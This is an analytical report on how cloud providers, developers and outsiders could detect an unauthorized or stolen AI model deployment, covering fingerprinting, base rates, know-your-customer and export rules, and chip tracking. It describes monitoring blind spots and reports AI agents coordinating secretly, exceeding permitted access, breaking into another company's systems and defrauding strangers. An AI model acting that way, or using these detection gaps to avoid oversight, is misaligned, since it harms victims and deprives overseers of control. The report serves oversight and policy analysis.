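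A cloud provider can probably tell training from inference more easily than it can tell one language model from another. In training, the chips exchange large amounts of data after each round and regularly save a copy of the model to disk. Inference writes little to disk, and its load depends on incoming requests. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could often make this broad distinction from data they already have, without looking at the customer's content.

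These accuracy figures probably won't hold for a stolen frontier model. The researchers had examples of every program on a fixed list, as in the tests on encrypted traffic, but a provider has no recording of a stolen model. Different serving software would probably change the readings too.

Even a perfect classifier would find mostly lawful AI servers, and a perfect reading of electricity meters would have the same problem.

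### Could a provider recognise one particular model?

The simplest clue is the model's size. If a developer told cloud providers that its model takes up 5.4 TB, the providers could look for customers who load about that much data into accelerator memory. But many models have similar sizes, storing the same model with fewer bits per weight shrinks it, and the developer may not want to reveal the figure.

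The model's answers are much better evidence of which model is running. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identified, with over 95% accuracy, which of 42 language model versions was answering, using as few as eight carefully chosen questions. The method requires access to the model but not its weights, so it could work against someone who sells access to a stolen model. A cloud provider can't use it on a customer's private server, because it can't send questions to the model there.

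The remaining option is to identify the weights file itself. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents. Two different files practically never have the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so a developer could give providers the hash of even an unreleased model. Computing it takes only minutes, even for files as large as K3's. Some consumer storage services already use a similar method to find known images of child sexual abuse.

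A hash matches only an exact copy of a file, so changing a single number in the model's weights produces a different hash. Ordinary work with a model often changes much more, because serving programs often require the weights in another format, operators compress them to save memory, and further training alters their values. Hashing each block of the file separately would still detect a copy with a local change, but converting every number to a different format would change all the blocks. Hash matching therefore gives almost no false alarms but could miss many real cases.

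Comparing the models' weights is more robust. *HuRef* (2023), by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, treats a model's weights as one long list of numbers that defines a direction in space. It found that this direction hardly changes when developers train a finished model further, but differs between models trained separately. Deliberate changes to the weights can defeat the simplest comparison, so the paper also introduces measures that withstand some of them. All of these methods need the suspect model's weights. Showing that a private server runs a particular stolen model seems to require either those weights or the chance to question the model.

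### Ten customers in a million

Suppose a provider has one million customers, ten of whom run an unauthorized model. It has a test that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent customers, which would be far better than anything in the research above. Then

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

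If an analyst needs four hours for each alarm, checking them all would take one person about two years. A large provider could do that once. If another thousand customers triggered the test every month, the provider would need a team of about 24, who would spend 99% of their time investigating innocent customers.

A second signal can rule out most of the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. For example, if it catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers, applying it to the accounts that the first test flagged leaves about eight real cases and ten false alarms.

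| Checks | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Plus an unrelated second signal | 7.9 | 10 | 44% |
| Plus a second signal that makes similar mistakes | 7.9 | 300 | 2.6% |
| Plus a hash match that finds half the copies | 5 | close to 0 | nearly 100% |

The table's third row is the most worrying case because the second test also flags 30% of the first test's false alarms, so the provider gains very little. If the first test looks for accelerators that run agents around the clock, its false alarms will mostly be AI start-ups. A second test that looks for new companies with fast-growing accelerator use will flag many of the same start-ups. A complaint from someone the account attacked, or a developer's report of a transfer to the account's address, would be much closer to an unrelated signal.

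The same problem affects the shortcut of examining only customers with enough hardware, because a test for AI work will make most of its mistakes on people who do AI work. For example, 5,000 of the million customers might have ever rented eight new accelerators at once. If all 1,000 false alarms come from those 5,000, the shortcut removes none of them, and the test wrongly flags about 20% of the customers who matter, compared with 0.1% of all customers. If the false alarms were instead spread evenly over all customers, only about five would be left, and two alarms in three would be real.

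A provider would also struggle to show that its test catches 99% of cases, since there are no publicly known cases to try it on. It could run authorized copies as a drill and count how many the test finds. Even if the test found 100 out of 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 97%, and the drills would only represent thieves who behave as the provider imagines.

### How small the three scales are

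Ordinary AI use now takes so much computing power that even the large cluster hardly stands out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were probably running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

The table counts each current accelerator as 2.53 H100s to make the reference scales comparable with these totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives that figure for the GB200. The last row uses the median estimate of OpenAI's computing power from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), 1.74 million H100s (90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million).

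| | Single server | Single rack | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent in H100s | 20 | 180 | 25,000 |
| Share of the world's running AI compute | 1 in 790,000 | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 630 |
| Compared with OpenAI's use | 1 in 86,000 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 69 |

These figures are for the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled during that year, and if it grew as fast in 2026, the shares are now about a third as large.

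This type of rack is also common. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025. If all of them went into 72-chip racks, as Epoch AI assumes, they would fill about 48,000 racks.

A lease of 10,000 chips would not be unusual in itself either. Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 12 times the computing power of the large cluster. But Anthropic is well known in the industry, and an unknown customer would face more questions.

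Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share overstates how much customer activity they could monitor, because Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI made its estimates and Google uses much of its hardware itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also attributes a significant minority of the world's compute to "Other" owners and leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China. An operator who wants to avoid attention has most reason to use the hardware that is hardest to count, such as smuggled chips.

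### Who has to check customers?

Banks must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim proposed similar duties for compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Providers would verify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk cases to the US government. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to cover frontier model development while leaving most customers alone, and to change as technology advances. They also pointed out that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, which is an advantage over controls on chip sales.

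In January 2021, the White House's *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for cloud providers' foreign customers, because hackers had attacked American targets from rented American servers. Providers would have to record a customer's name, national identification number, address and means of payment, including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets.

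The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published its draft three years later. It covered providers of infrastructure as a service, which means rented computers, storage and networks. BIS, the department's export-control agency, said that foreign resellers of US cloud services would also have to comply. A second part of the draft came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that providers would have to report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. This duty would apply if they knew of such a transaction or were aware of a high probability of one, so they could not avoid it by deliberately not looking.

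The draft never became law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked Biden's order. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, published by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, still treated it as unfinished in 2026.

Even if the reporting duty had been in force, it would have missed most unauthorized deployments, because it covered training. A thief who only runs a stolen model skips training, the step that needs tens of thousands of chips.

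Export law has since moved further than the customer-identification rules. For years, BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 opinion that the agency reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. The House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

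BIS (2026) narrowed the gap with its own rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and also covers data centres that take on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

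The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, where

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

at whichever number of bits gives the highest result. An H100 does 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which comes to about 15,800. A GB300 rack reaches about 4.3 million with four-bit operations. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s, or slightly under three of the newest racks. The single server reaches less than 4% of it and the single rack 36%, while the large cluster exceeds it 50 times over.

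To comply with the November rule, data centres anywhere in the world that use American chips have to find out where their customers' owners are based. Holland & Knight (2026) had already given chip sellers similar advice in June, telling them to investigate their customers' ownership and headquarters because a Chinese parent company can make a sale illegal even if the immediate buyer is elsewhere. The rule does not require data centres to check whether a customer has a right to the model it is running.

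The rule also abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a special export category for the weights of advanced models. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the older rule warned cloud providers that helping certain foreign companies train such a model was a "red flag". That warning presumably no longer applies, because the category was abolished.

The EU has no general duty of this kind for compute. Its AI Act regulates companies that develop, supply or use AI systems, but does not require companies that rent out accelerators to verify their customers. A separate cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but a paying customer who quietly runs a stolen model may never cause one. China's Cybersecurity Law goes further on identity by requiring real-name registration for many network services,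 and Chinese cloud companies routinely verify their customers. The authorities can learn from these checks who holds an account, but not which model is running on it.

### Are the checks worth it?

Cost was one of the main objections to the 2024 draft. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues called its requirements potentially burdensome and its definition of the covered services "expansive". The definition included content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers, proxies, and domain name lookup services. Identity checks on that scale would affect large numbers of small customers who couldn't run a frontier model.

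The objection is much weaker for accelerators. The single server rents for about $35,000 a month, so even a thorough check that cost $1,000 would add only 3% to the first month's bill. A duty to check customers that started at eight current accelerators would exempt nearly everyone who rents a web server, though it would still cover many honest start-ups and university groups. It would also start far below the level that Egan and Heim had in mind, which was meant for frontier training and is too high for catching a stolen copy.

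Privacy is a stronger objection to identity checks. Providers would hold identity numbers, addresses and payment details that are valuable to thieves, and most of the customers concerned would have done nothing wrong. Limiting the rule to foreigners doesn't avoid this, because the provider first has to establish who is foreign. But checking identity is less intrusive than reading memory or files, and a provider that knows its customers well has less need to inspect what they run.

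If only American providers had to check, some customers would go elsewhere, and those with something to hide would have the strongest reason to leave. The November rule partly addresses this by covering American chips in data centres abroad. Switching is also harder because few suppliers have B300s available at short notice. Neither the rule nor the shortage does much about older chips, smuggled chips or hardware that a state already owns.

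The usefulness of an identity check also depends on the operator. It could deter a criminal group that has to rent in its own name, and give investigators somewhere to start if a victim complains. It would do little against a state that can rent through a convincing company. It would do nothing against an operator using a hijacked account, because the provider would be verifying the account's real owner.

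## Could it go unnoticed in a data centre that already runs AI?

A small unauthorized deployment could probably run for days or weeks inside an AI company's own data centre before anyone stopped it. One in a state's own data centre could plausibly run for years. In both places it would add very little to the legitimate load, so measuring total compute or power would hardly help to detect it. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, they were running on machines OpenAI had assigned to them. Network scanning, a broken service and odd use of credentials set off the alarms.

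### One rack in a fleet of a million chips

The table compares the rack and the large cluster with Epoch AI's median estimates of five leading developers' computing power at the end of 2025. As before, each current accelerator counts as 2.53 H100s.

| Developer | Fleet in H100s | Single rack's share | Large cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 0.010% | 1.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 0.012% | 1.6% |
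| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.015% | 2.1% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.018% | 2.5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.030% | 4.1% |

The shares are smaller now because the fleets have grown. In a memo to investors, quoted by taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW of capacity by the end of 2026, up from 1.4 GW a year earlier. The large cluster's 19 MW would be about half a percent of the 2026 capacity.

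Ordinary variation in a data centre's computing load would hide a single rack, as would ordinary variation in its power use. A 1% change in the load on OpenAI's end-2025 fleet equals about 96 racks. Someone might notice the large cluster, mainly because other people's jobs would have to wait for chips.

An unauthorized deployment also might not produce the unexpected bill that exposes many cryptojackers. Cloud partners own virtually all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI. Under such a contract, a developer generally pays for a chip whether it is idle or busy.

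A developer can do much better by accounting for every chip:

unexplained chips = chips in use − chips assigned to approved jobs

This works like a utility's check on a transformer, and in principle it would find a single server in a fleet of any size, but its accuracy depends on the records. If OpenAI's fleet had consisted entirely of GB200s, it would have had about 690,000 of them, and errors in 0.1% of the records would leave 690 chips, or nearly ten racks, unexplained on an ordinary day. The check also fails if the unauthorized job is on the approved list under an employee's name, so employees would have to confirm periodically that the jobs listed under their names are theirs.

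### How long would an internal copy last?

METR's risk report found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments inside the four companies it examined. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both of these limits apply only if the company already suspects something.

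A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he thought an unauthorized deployment of roughly one copy of an existing frontier model was possible. He expected the company to catch it within a few days, or weeks at most, because a model has to take many actions to achieve anything and each one could expose it.

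If that copy were the size of Kimi K3, it would run about seven agents. Over two weeks of uninterrupted work, they would put in roughly 2,400 hours in total, a little more than one person works in a year. That could be enough to do damage, for instance by planting weaknesses for later use, though the researcher expected the company to find and undo most of the damage once it caught the model.

The estimate is one person's judgement about one company, and it rests partly on how badly early-2026 models did at this kind of task. METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for defeating its monitoring, half of them effective, and the models could barely tell which ones would work. Models have improved a great deal since then.

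An agent's motive also affects the size of the deployment. METR found that agents routinely overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that only wants more compute for its current task has little reason to build something large or lasting. Its deployment would be hard to notice from its size, but the agent would also have less reason to plan to survive an investigation.

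### Ten weeks at OpenAI

The best evidence on how quickly a developer notices what its own agents are doing comes from the incident that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were approved copies, not stolen weights, and ran on approved compute in training runs and security tests. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it.

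| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first unsanctioned message for other agents on an internal service | None |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know the board existed |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning | Staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test could continue |
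| 4 July | Heavy agent activity made the internal service unavailable | OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating more widely |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

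How long the activity went undetected depends on what counts as discovery. Someone at OpenAI saw part of it about two weeks after the first message. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came after 68 days. The break-in went unrecognised for about nine days, until 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had announced it without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI therefore noticed something on four occasions but understood how serious it was only on the last. In June, the staff on call worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. Multiplying the chance of noticing by the chance of recognising leaves out a third step, deciding to act, which is where the June alert failed. When a test is meant to measure hacking ability, staff can easily attribute signs of hacking to the test.

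None of the four signs was a rise in compute use. The July outage came closest, because the volume of activity caused it, but the staff noticed it because a service had stopped working. A less active group of agents might not have broken anything.

The agents would have been hard to spot in compute figures in any case. METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that used the message board, 700 of which went on to take part in the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. If all 1,200 had worked at once, and had needed as much hardware as agents running K3, they would have filled about five racks, or 0.05% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI had also assigned that hardware to them itself.

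OpenAI established what had happened using records from outside the company. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service and the same storage account. If a deployment never attacked anyone, investigators would have no victim's records to compare with their own.

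The shutdown also shows that a company can overlook a little-used copy of its own model. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 29 July, it found and stopped another version that was still running with little traffic. The technical report gives no sign that anyone had hidden it. Finding it took six extra days even though OpenAI had mobilised the whole organisation and was searching its own systems for a single family of models.

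### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main change is to monitor chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. A monitoring system reads this text along with the model's actions and flags signs of deception, data theft or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. It now requires them for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its newer Astra-class models, the rule also covers inference with tools.

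The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who must hear about a warning and who can stop a run.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after improving its monitoring on the kinds of behaviour the incident had revealed, so it is little evidence of how well the monitors would detect behaviour nobody has seen yet.

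Chain-of-thought monitoring can catch an approved agent that is planning to start an unapproved copy. Once that copy is running outside the normal systems, its reasoning may go unread, so other changes matter more. OpenAI has further restricted access to weights, begun to record network and account activity in the same way across its research systems, and started to build tools that can find and stop evaluations by type of job, agent or task. If those tools had existed in July and their records had included the forgotten copy, they might have shortened the search for it.

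### A state or company with its own halls

If the data centre's owner stole the model, however, the staff know about it or at least have no reason to question it. A company would still need engineers to load and maintain the stolen model, and any of them could report it. A state can keep the work secret by law. Outsiders have to rely mainly on satellite images, records of chip shipments and public purchasing documents.

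Analysts can use satellite images of a new hall, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation to estimate how much computing power the site could hold. This works best for very large sites. Epoch AI estimated that the most advanced site in OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, was already running at about 0.6 GW. The large cluster and its cooling would use 4% of the power of such a site, and the rack would fit in a corner of one room.

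Outside estimates of a company's whole chip fleet can be fairly accurate. Epoch AI inferred, mainly from two Amazon campuses, that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using Amazon's Trainium2 chips equivalent to 500,000 to 700,000 H100s. In April 2026, Anthropic said it used over a million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to at least 660,000 H100s. The dates differ by a few months, but the estimate was clearly about right.

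Working out who is using a building is harder. The smaller of those campuses, in Mississippi, has about as much computing power as eight large clusters. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably its only user but isn't sure, even though the site is American and belongs to a listed company. Identifying the model would be harder still, because an image doesn't show which one is running. A government that already owns AI data centres also wouldn't need to build a new one for a stolen model.

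### How much hardware has moved unseen?

Smuggling is the best test of how well outsiders track AI chips, because the US government, Nvidia and several newspapers have been looking for smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of the AI computing power in China, enough for 26 large clusters.

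Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. One counts chips that left legitimate supply chains. In simplified form, it is

smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that reached China / share of smuggling that comes to light

Public allegations of smuggling add up to nearly 300,000 H100s. If half of those chips reached China and a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, the true total is about 600,000. The total falls to about 190,000 if 80% of smuggling comes to light, and rises to 1.5 million if only 10% does. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose its figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect roughly 25% and 33% of cases respectively.

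Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged chips. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of a server maker. In the other, a cloud company in Southeast Asia had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at the company's sites. A developer can run the same kind of check on its own fleet. Nobody has proved that the 50,000 unexplained chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

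The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. Its median is about 700,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The agreement is encouraging, but earlier studies add little independent support. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting dealers from that work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk based its own estimate on the CNAS figure.

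Purchasing and trade records show far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In Asian trade data, it also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million, which would have held about 440 chips at the same price per chip. The total of about 500 chips is roughly 0.1% of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, since it counted only chips that the documents named.

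Such cases often take a long time to become public. Some of the shipments C4ADS reported in September 2026 dated from 2023, more than two and a half years earlier. In the server maker's case, prosecutors say $510 million worth of equipment reached China in April and May 2025, and the charges were public by April 2026. Officials had put some shipments on hold well before then, so the government knew sooner than the public did.

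Much of what is known about this trade came from dealers who advertise to strangers, so reporters could call them, see contracts and photograph the chips. A laboratory that runs a stolen model for its own government doesn't need customers, so it wouldn't have to expose itself in this way.

Tracking chips is also of little use for finding the smaller deployments. Eight accelerators are enough for a copy of K3, while the estimates of smuggled hardware are uncertain by more than a million H100s. A state may also own plenty of legally imported chips, or make its own, which cross no border. The Council on Foreign Relations considers 800,000 AI chips a very aggressive assumption for Huawei's output in 2025, double the highest public estimates. Even if Huawei made half that number, the state could set aside 1% of them and have thousands of chips for a secret project, although they are weaker than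 Nvidia's and a thief would have to adapt the serving software. Chip counts are useful for judging whether a country could run thousands of stolen copies or train a rival model, but nearly any country has enough chips to run one copy.

### Could the answers give it away?

Outsiders who can't inspect the machines might still recognise the model by its answers, as LLMmap does. *AdaptPrint* (2026) calls such methods "black-box". According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), they are less reliable than comparing the weights because answers vary from one attempt to the next.

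*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box method that compares how two models' answers change when a question is altered. The tester puts a question to the original model and the suspect, then repeats it with small alterations. For each model, the tester records how each alteration changes the answer and subtracts that model's average change. The tester then compares the results for the same alteration across the two models. If one model derives from the other, these results should match more closely than they would by chance. On a standard set of tests, the method consistently beat other black-box methods that need no training.

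Like LLMmap, this method could work against an operator who sells access to a model, and perhaps against one whose agents reply to strangers, for example in an email fraud. If a state uses a stolen model to analyse documents or write software, outsiders have no way to send the model questions.

Sometimes only finished text is available. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a trained program could tell which model had written a text almost as well after another model had paraphrased it or translated it into Chinese as before. Accuracy fell by more than 38% for summaries but stayed well above chance. So the models differ in what they write about as well as in their wording.

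Models can be harder to tell apart by their everyday text. *Beyond Via* (2026) had several models polish the abstracts of academic papers, then trained a program to identify which model had polished each one. The program was right about 80% to 90% of the time when choosing between two models (guessing would give 50%) and about 60% with four (guessing would give 25%). It also fairly often mistook human writing for a model's.

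Several texts from the same source are much better evidence than one. If the program is right 85% of the time when choosing between two models, and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 11 texts is right 99.7% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because texts from one campaign share a subject and a style, so the mistakes aren't independent. As in the tests on encrypted traffic, the true source may also be missing from the program's list.

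Even a correct match may be weak evidence of an unauthorized deployment. Millions of people use Claude and GPT legitimately, so a phishing email in Claude's style most likely came from an ordinary account or a stolen key. A model trained on Claude's answers could also write like Claude, which would point to distillation rather than theft. Text can also carry a false signature, and *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) examines whether a writer can rewrite a text so that a program attributes it to a different model of their choice.

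A watermark, a pattern the developer deliberately adds to the model's text, could be stronger evidence. A stolen copy still produces the watermark if it was trained into the weights, but not if the developer's serving software adds it to each answer and the thief has only the weights.

A stolen model's answers would be most revealing if the model were unreleased. Ordinary customers would have no access to it, so text that closely matched its output would point to a leak, a stolen internal key or a stolen copy. But only the developer would have samples for comparison, and someone would first have to send it the suspicious text.

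## What would payment systems see?

To a bank or card company, an unauthorized deployment would mostly look like a customer paying for cloud computing. Banks look for stolen money and people under sanctions, and the rent for a stolen model might involve neither. One successful fraud group could afford the single server or the single rack. The large cluster would cost about $526 million a year, nearly two-thirds of what victims worldwide paid ransomware gangs in 2025. AI agents trying to earn money on their own have so far brought in far less than they cost to run.

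### How much income does each scale need?

At $6 per chip-hour, the single server rents for about $35,000 a month, the rack for $315,000 and the cluster for $44 million. Someone who pays with the proceeds of crime needs more than that, because the authorities freeze some of the money and launderers charge for their help:

income needed = rent / ((1 − share frozen) × (1 − launderers' fee))

If the authorities freeze a fifth of the money and launderers keep a tenth of the rest, the operator has to take in 1.39 times the rent, or about $49,000, $438,000 and $61 million a month. Both percentages are only illustrative. A state can pay the rent from its budget, and an operator using hijacked machines pays no rent.

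Business email fraud is a useful comparison because it mostly requires persuasive writing. The criminal poses as a supplier, lawyer or manager and gets someone to send money to the wrong account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses, or about $123,000 per complaint. One extra fraud of that size every three and a half months would pay for the single server.

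Ransomware gangs took in about $820 million in 2025, according to figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis (Computing, *Ransomware payments at record low*). The same firm estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*). The table shows a year's rent as a share of each total.

| Criminal income in 2025 | Single server ($420,000 a year) | Single rack ($3.8 million) | Large cluster ($526 million) |
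|---|---|---|---|
| Business email fraud, $3.05 billion | 0.01% | 0.12% | 17% |
| Ransomware, $820 million | 0.05% | 0.46% | 64% |
| North Korean crypto theft, $2 billion | 0.02% | 0.19% | 26% |

The true totals are probably higher. Victims reported only $32 million in ransomware losses to the FBI, which calls that figure artificially low because some victims don't state a loss. Chainalysis first put 2024's ransomware payments at $813 million and later raised that to $892 million. A similar revision would bring 2025 to about $900 million, and the cluster would still cost more than half that amount.

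Much larger published figures for crypto crime are a poor guide to what criminals could spend on chips, because they measure transaction volume. crypto.news reports Chainalysis' estimate that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) puts laundering at over $82 billion. A single rouble-backed token processed over $93 billion, much of it presumably trade by sanctioned Russian businesses.

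Some individual fraud groups could afford to rent the rack. In December 2025, Indian police working with the FBI broke up a call-centre network in Noida that had cost over 600 Americans more than $48.7 million. If the organisers kept only a tenth of that, they could have rented the rack for 15 months. The whole sum would have paid for the large cluster for 34 days.

### Can AI agents earn the money themselves?

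A model that copied itself out of its developer's control would have no fraud network behind it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an agent as self-funding when

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud rental + transaction fees + cost of failed attempts

With seven agents on the single server, each must earn about $6.90 an hour to cover the rent. On a fully used rack, $1.70 is enough. A competent human programmer costs many times as much, so covering the rent looks easy for models that can do a day's programming unaided.

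Yet the best public models can't clear it by running a business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs.

That is about 72 cents of revenue per business per hour. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and took in about $1.80 an hour per business. This would roughly pay for one agent on the rack if the business had no other costs, but Fable spent more on advertising than it took in. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with around 4% for businesses run by people. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it did little to sell anything and turned away paying customers.

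Three days is a short time to build a business, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with fewer limits. Seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam until one recipient complained publicly. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it billed strangers over $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The researchers voided the invoices. The agents spent about $2,800 on inference, or $5.60 per agent-hour, although most of them were inactive for much of the test.

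Longer trials haven't gone much better. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the model's tokens often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes a shop whose owners gave another agent $100,000 and a three-year lease. The agent predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found that the shop was losing money quickly in September.

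The best counter-example is the AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, which installed it, told Fortune (2026) that he doesn't think humans could do much better. But the machine has a building full of customers, and vending machines don't make much money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of such a business, GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515, about two weeks' rent for the single server.

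Finding buyers seems to be harder for these agents than doing the work. A developer in Poland, who describes his experiment in a funding application on Manifund, gave an agent a small crypto wallet and told it to pay for itself. It entered 50 contests and similar paid tasks, had no submission rejected and won two first places, one against 128 people. After a month it had earned $1.11 and run up about $300 in server costs. The developer admits that the problem may be this particular agent. A stolen model would also compete with ordinary AI providers, since customers can buy cheap AI work from them directly.

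Theft could pay much better, and the business tests don't measure it. In December 2025, Anthropic and its research fellows published a simulation in which AI agents attacked smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. On contracts that criminals had robbed after the models' training data ended, the agents found attacks worth $4.6 million, enough to rent the rack for over a year. Among 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, GPT-5 found attacks worth only $3,694, at a cost of $3,476. Both results come from models now well behind the best, so today's agents could probably steal considerably more.

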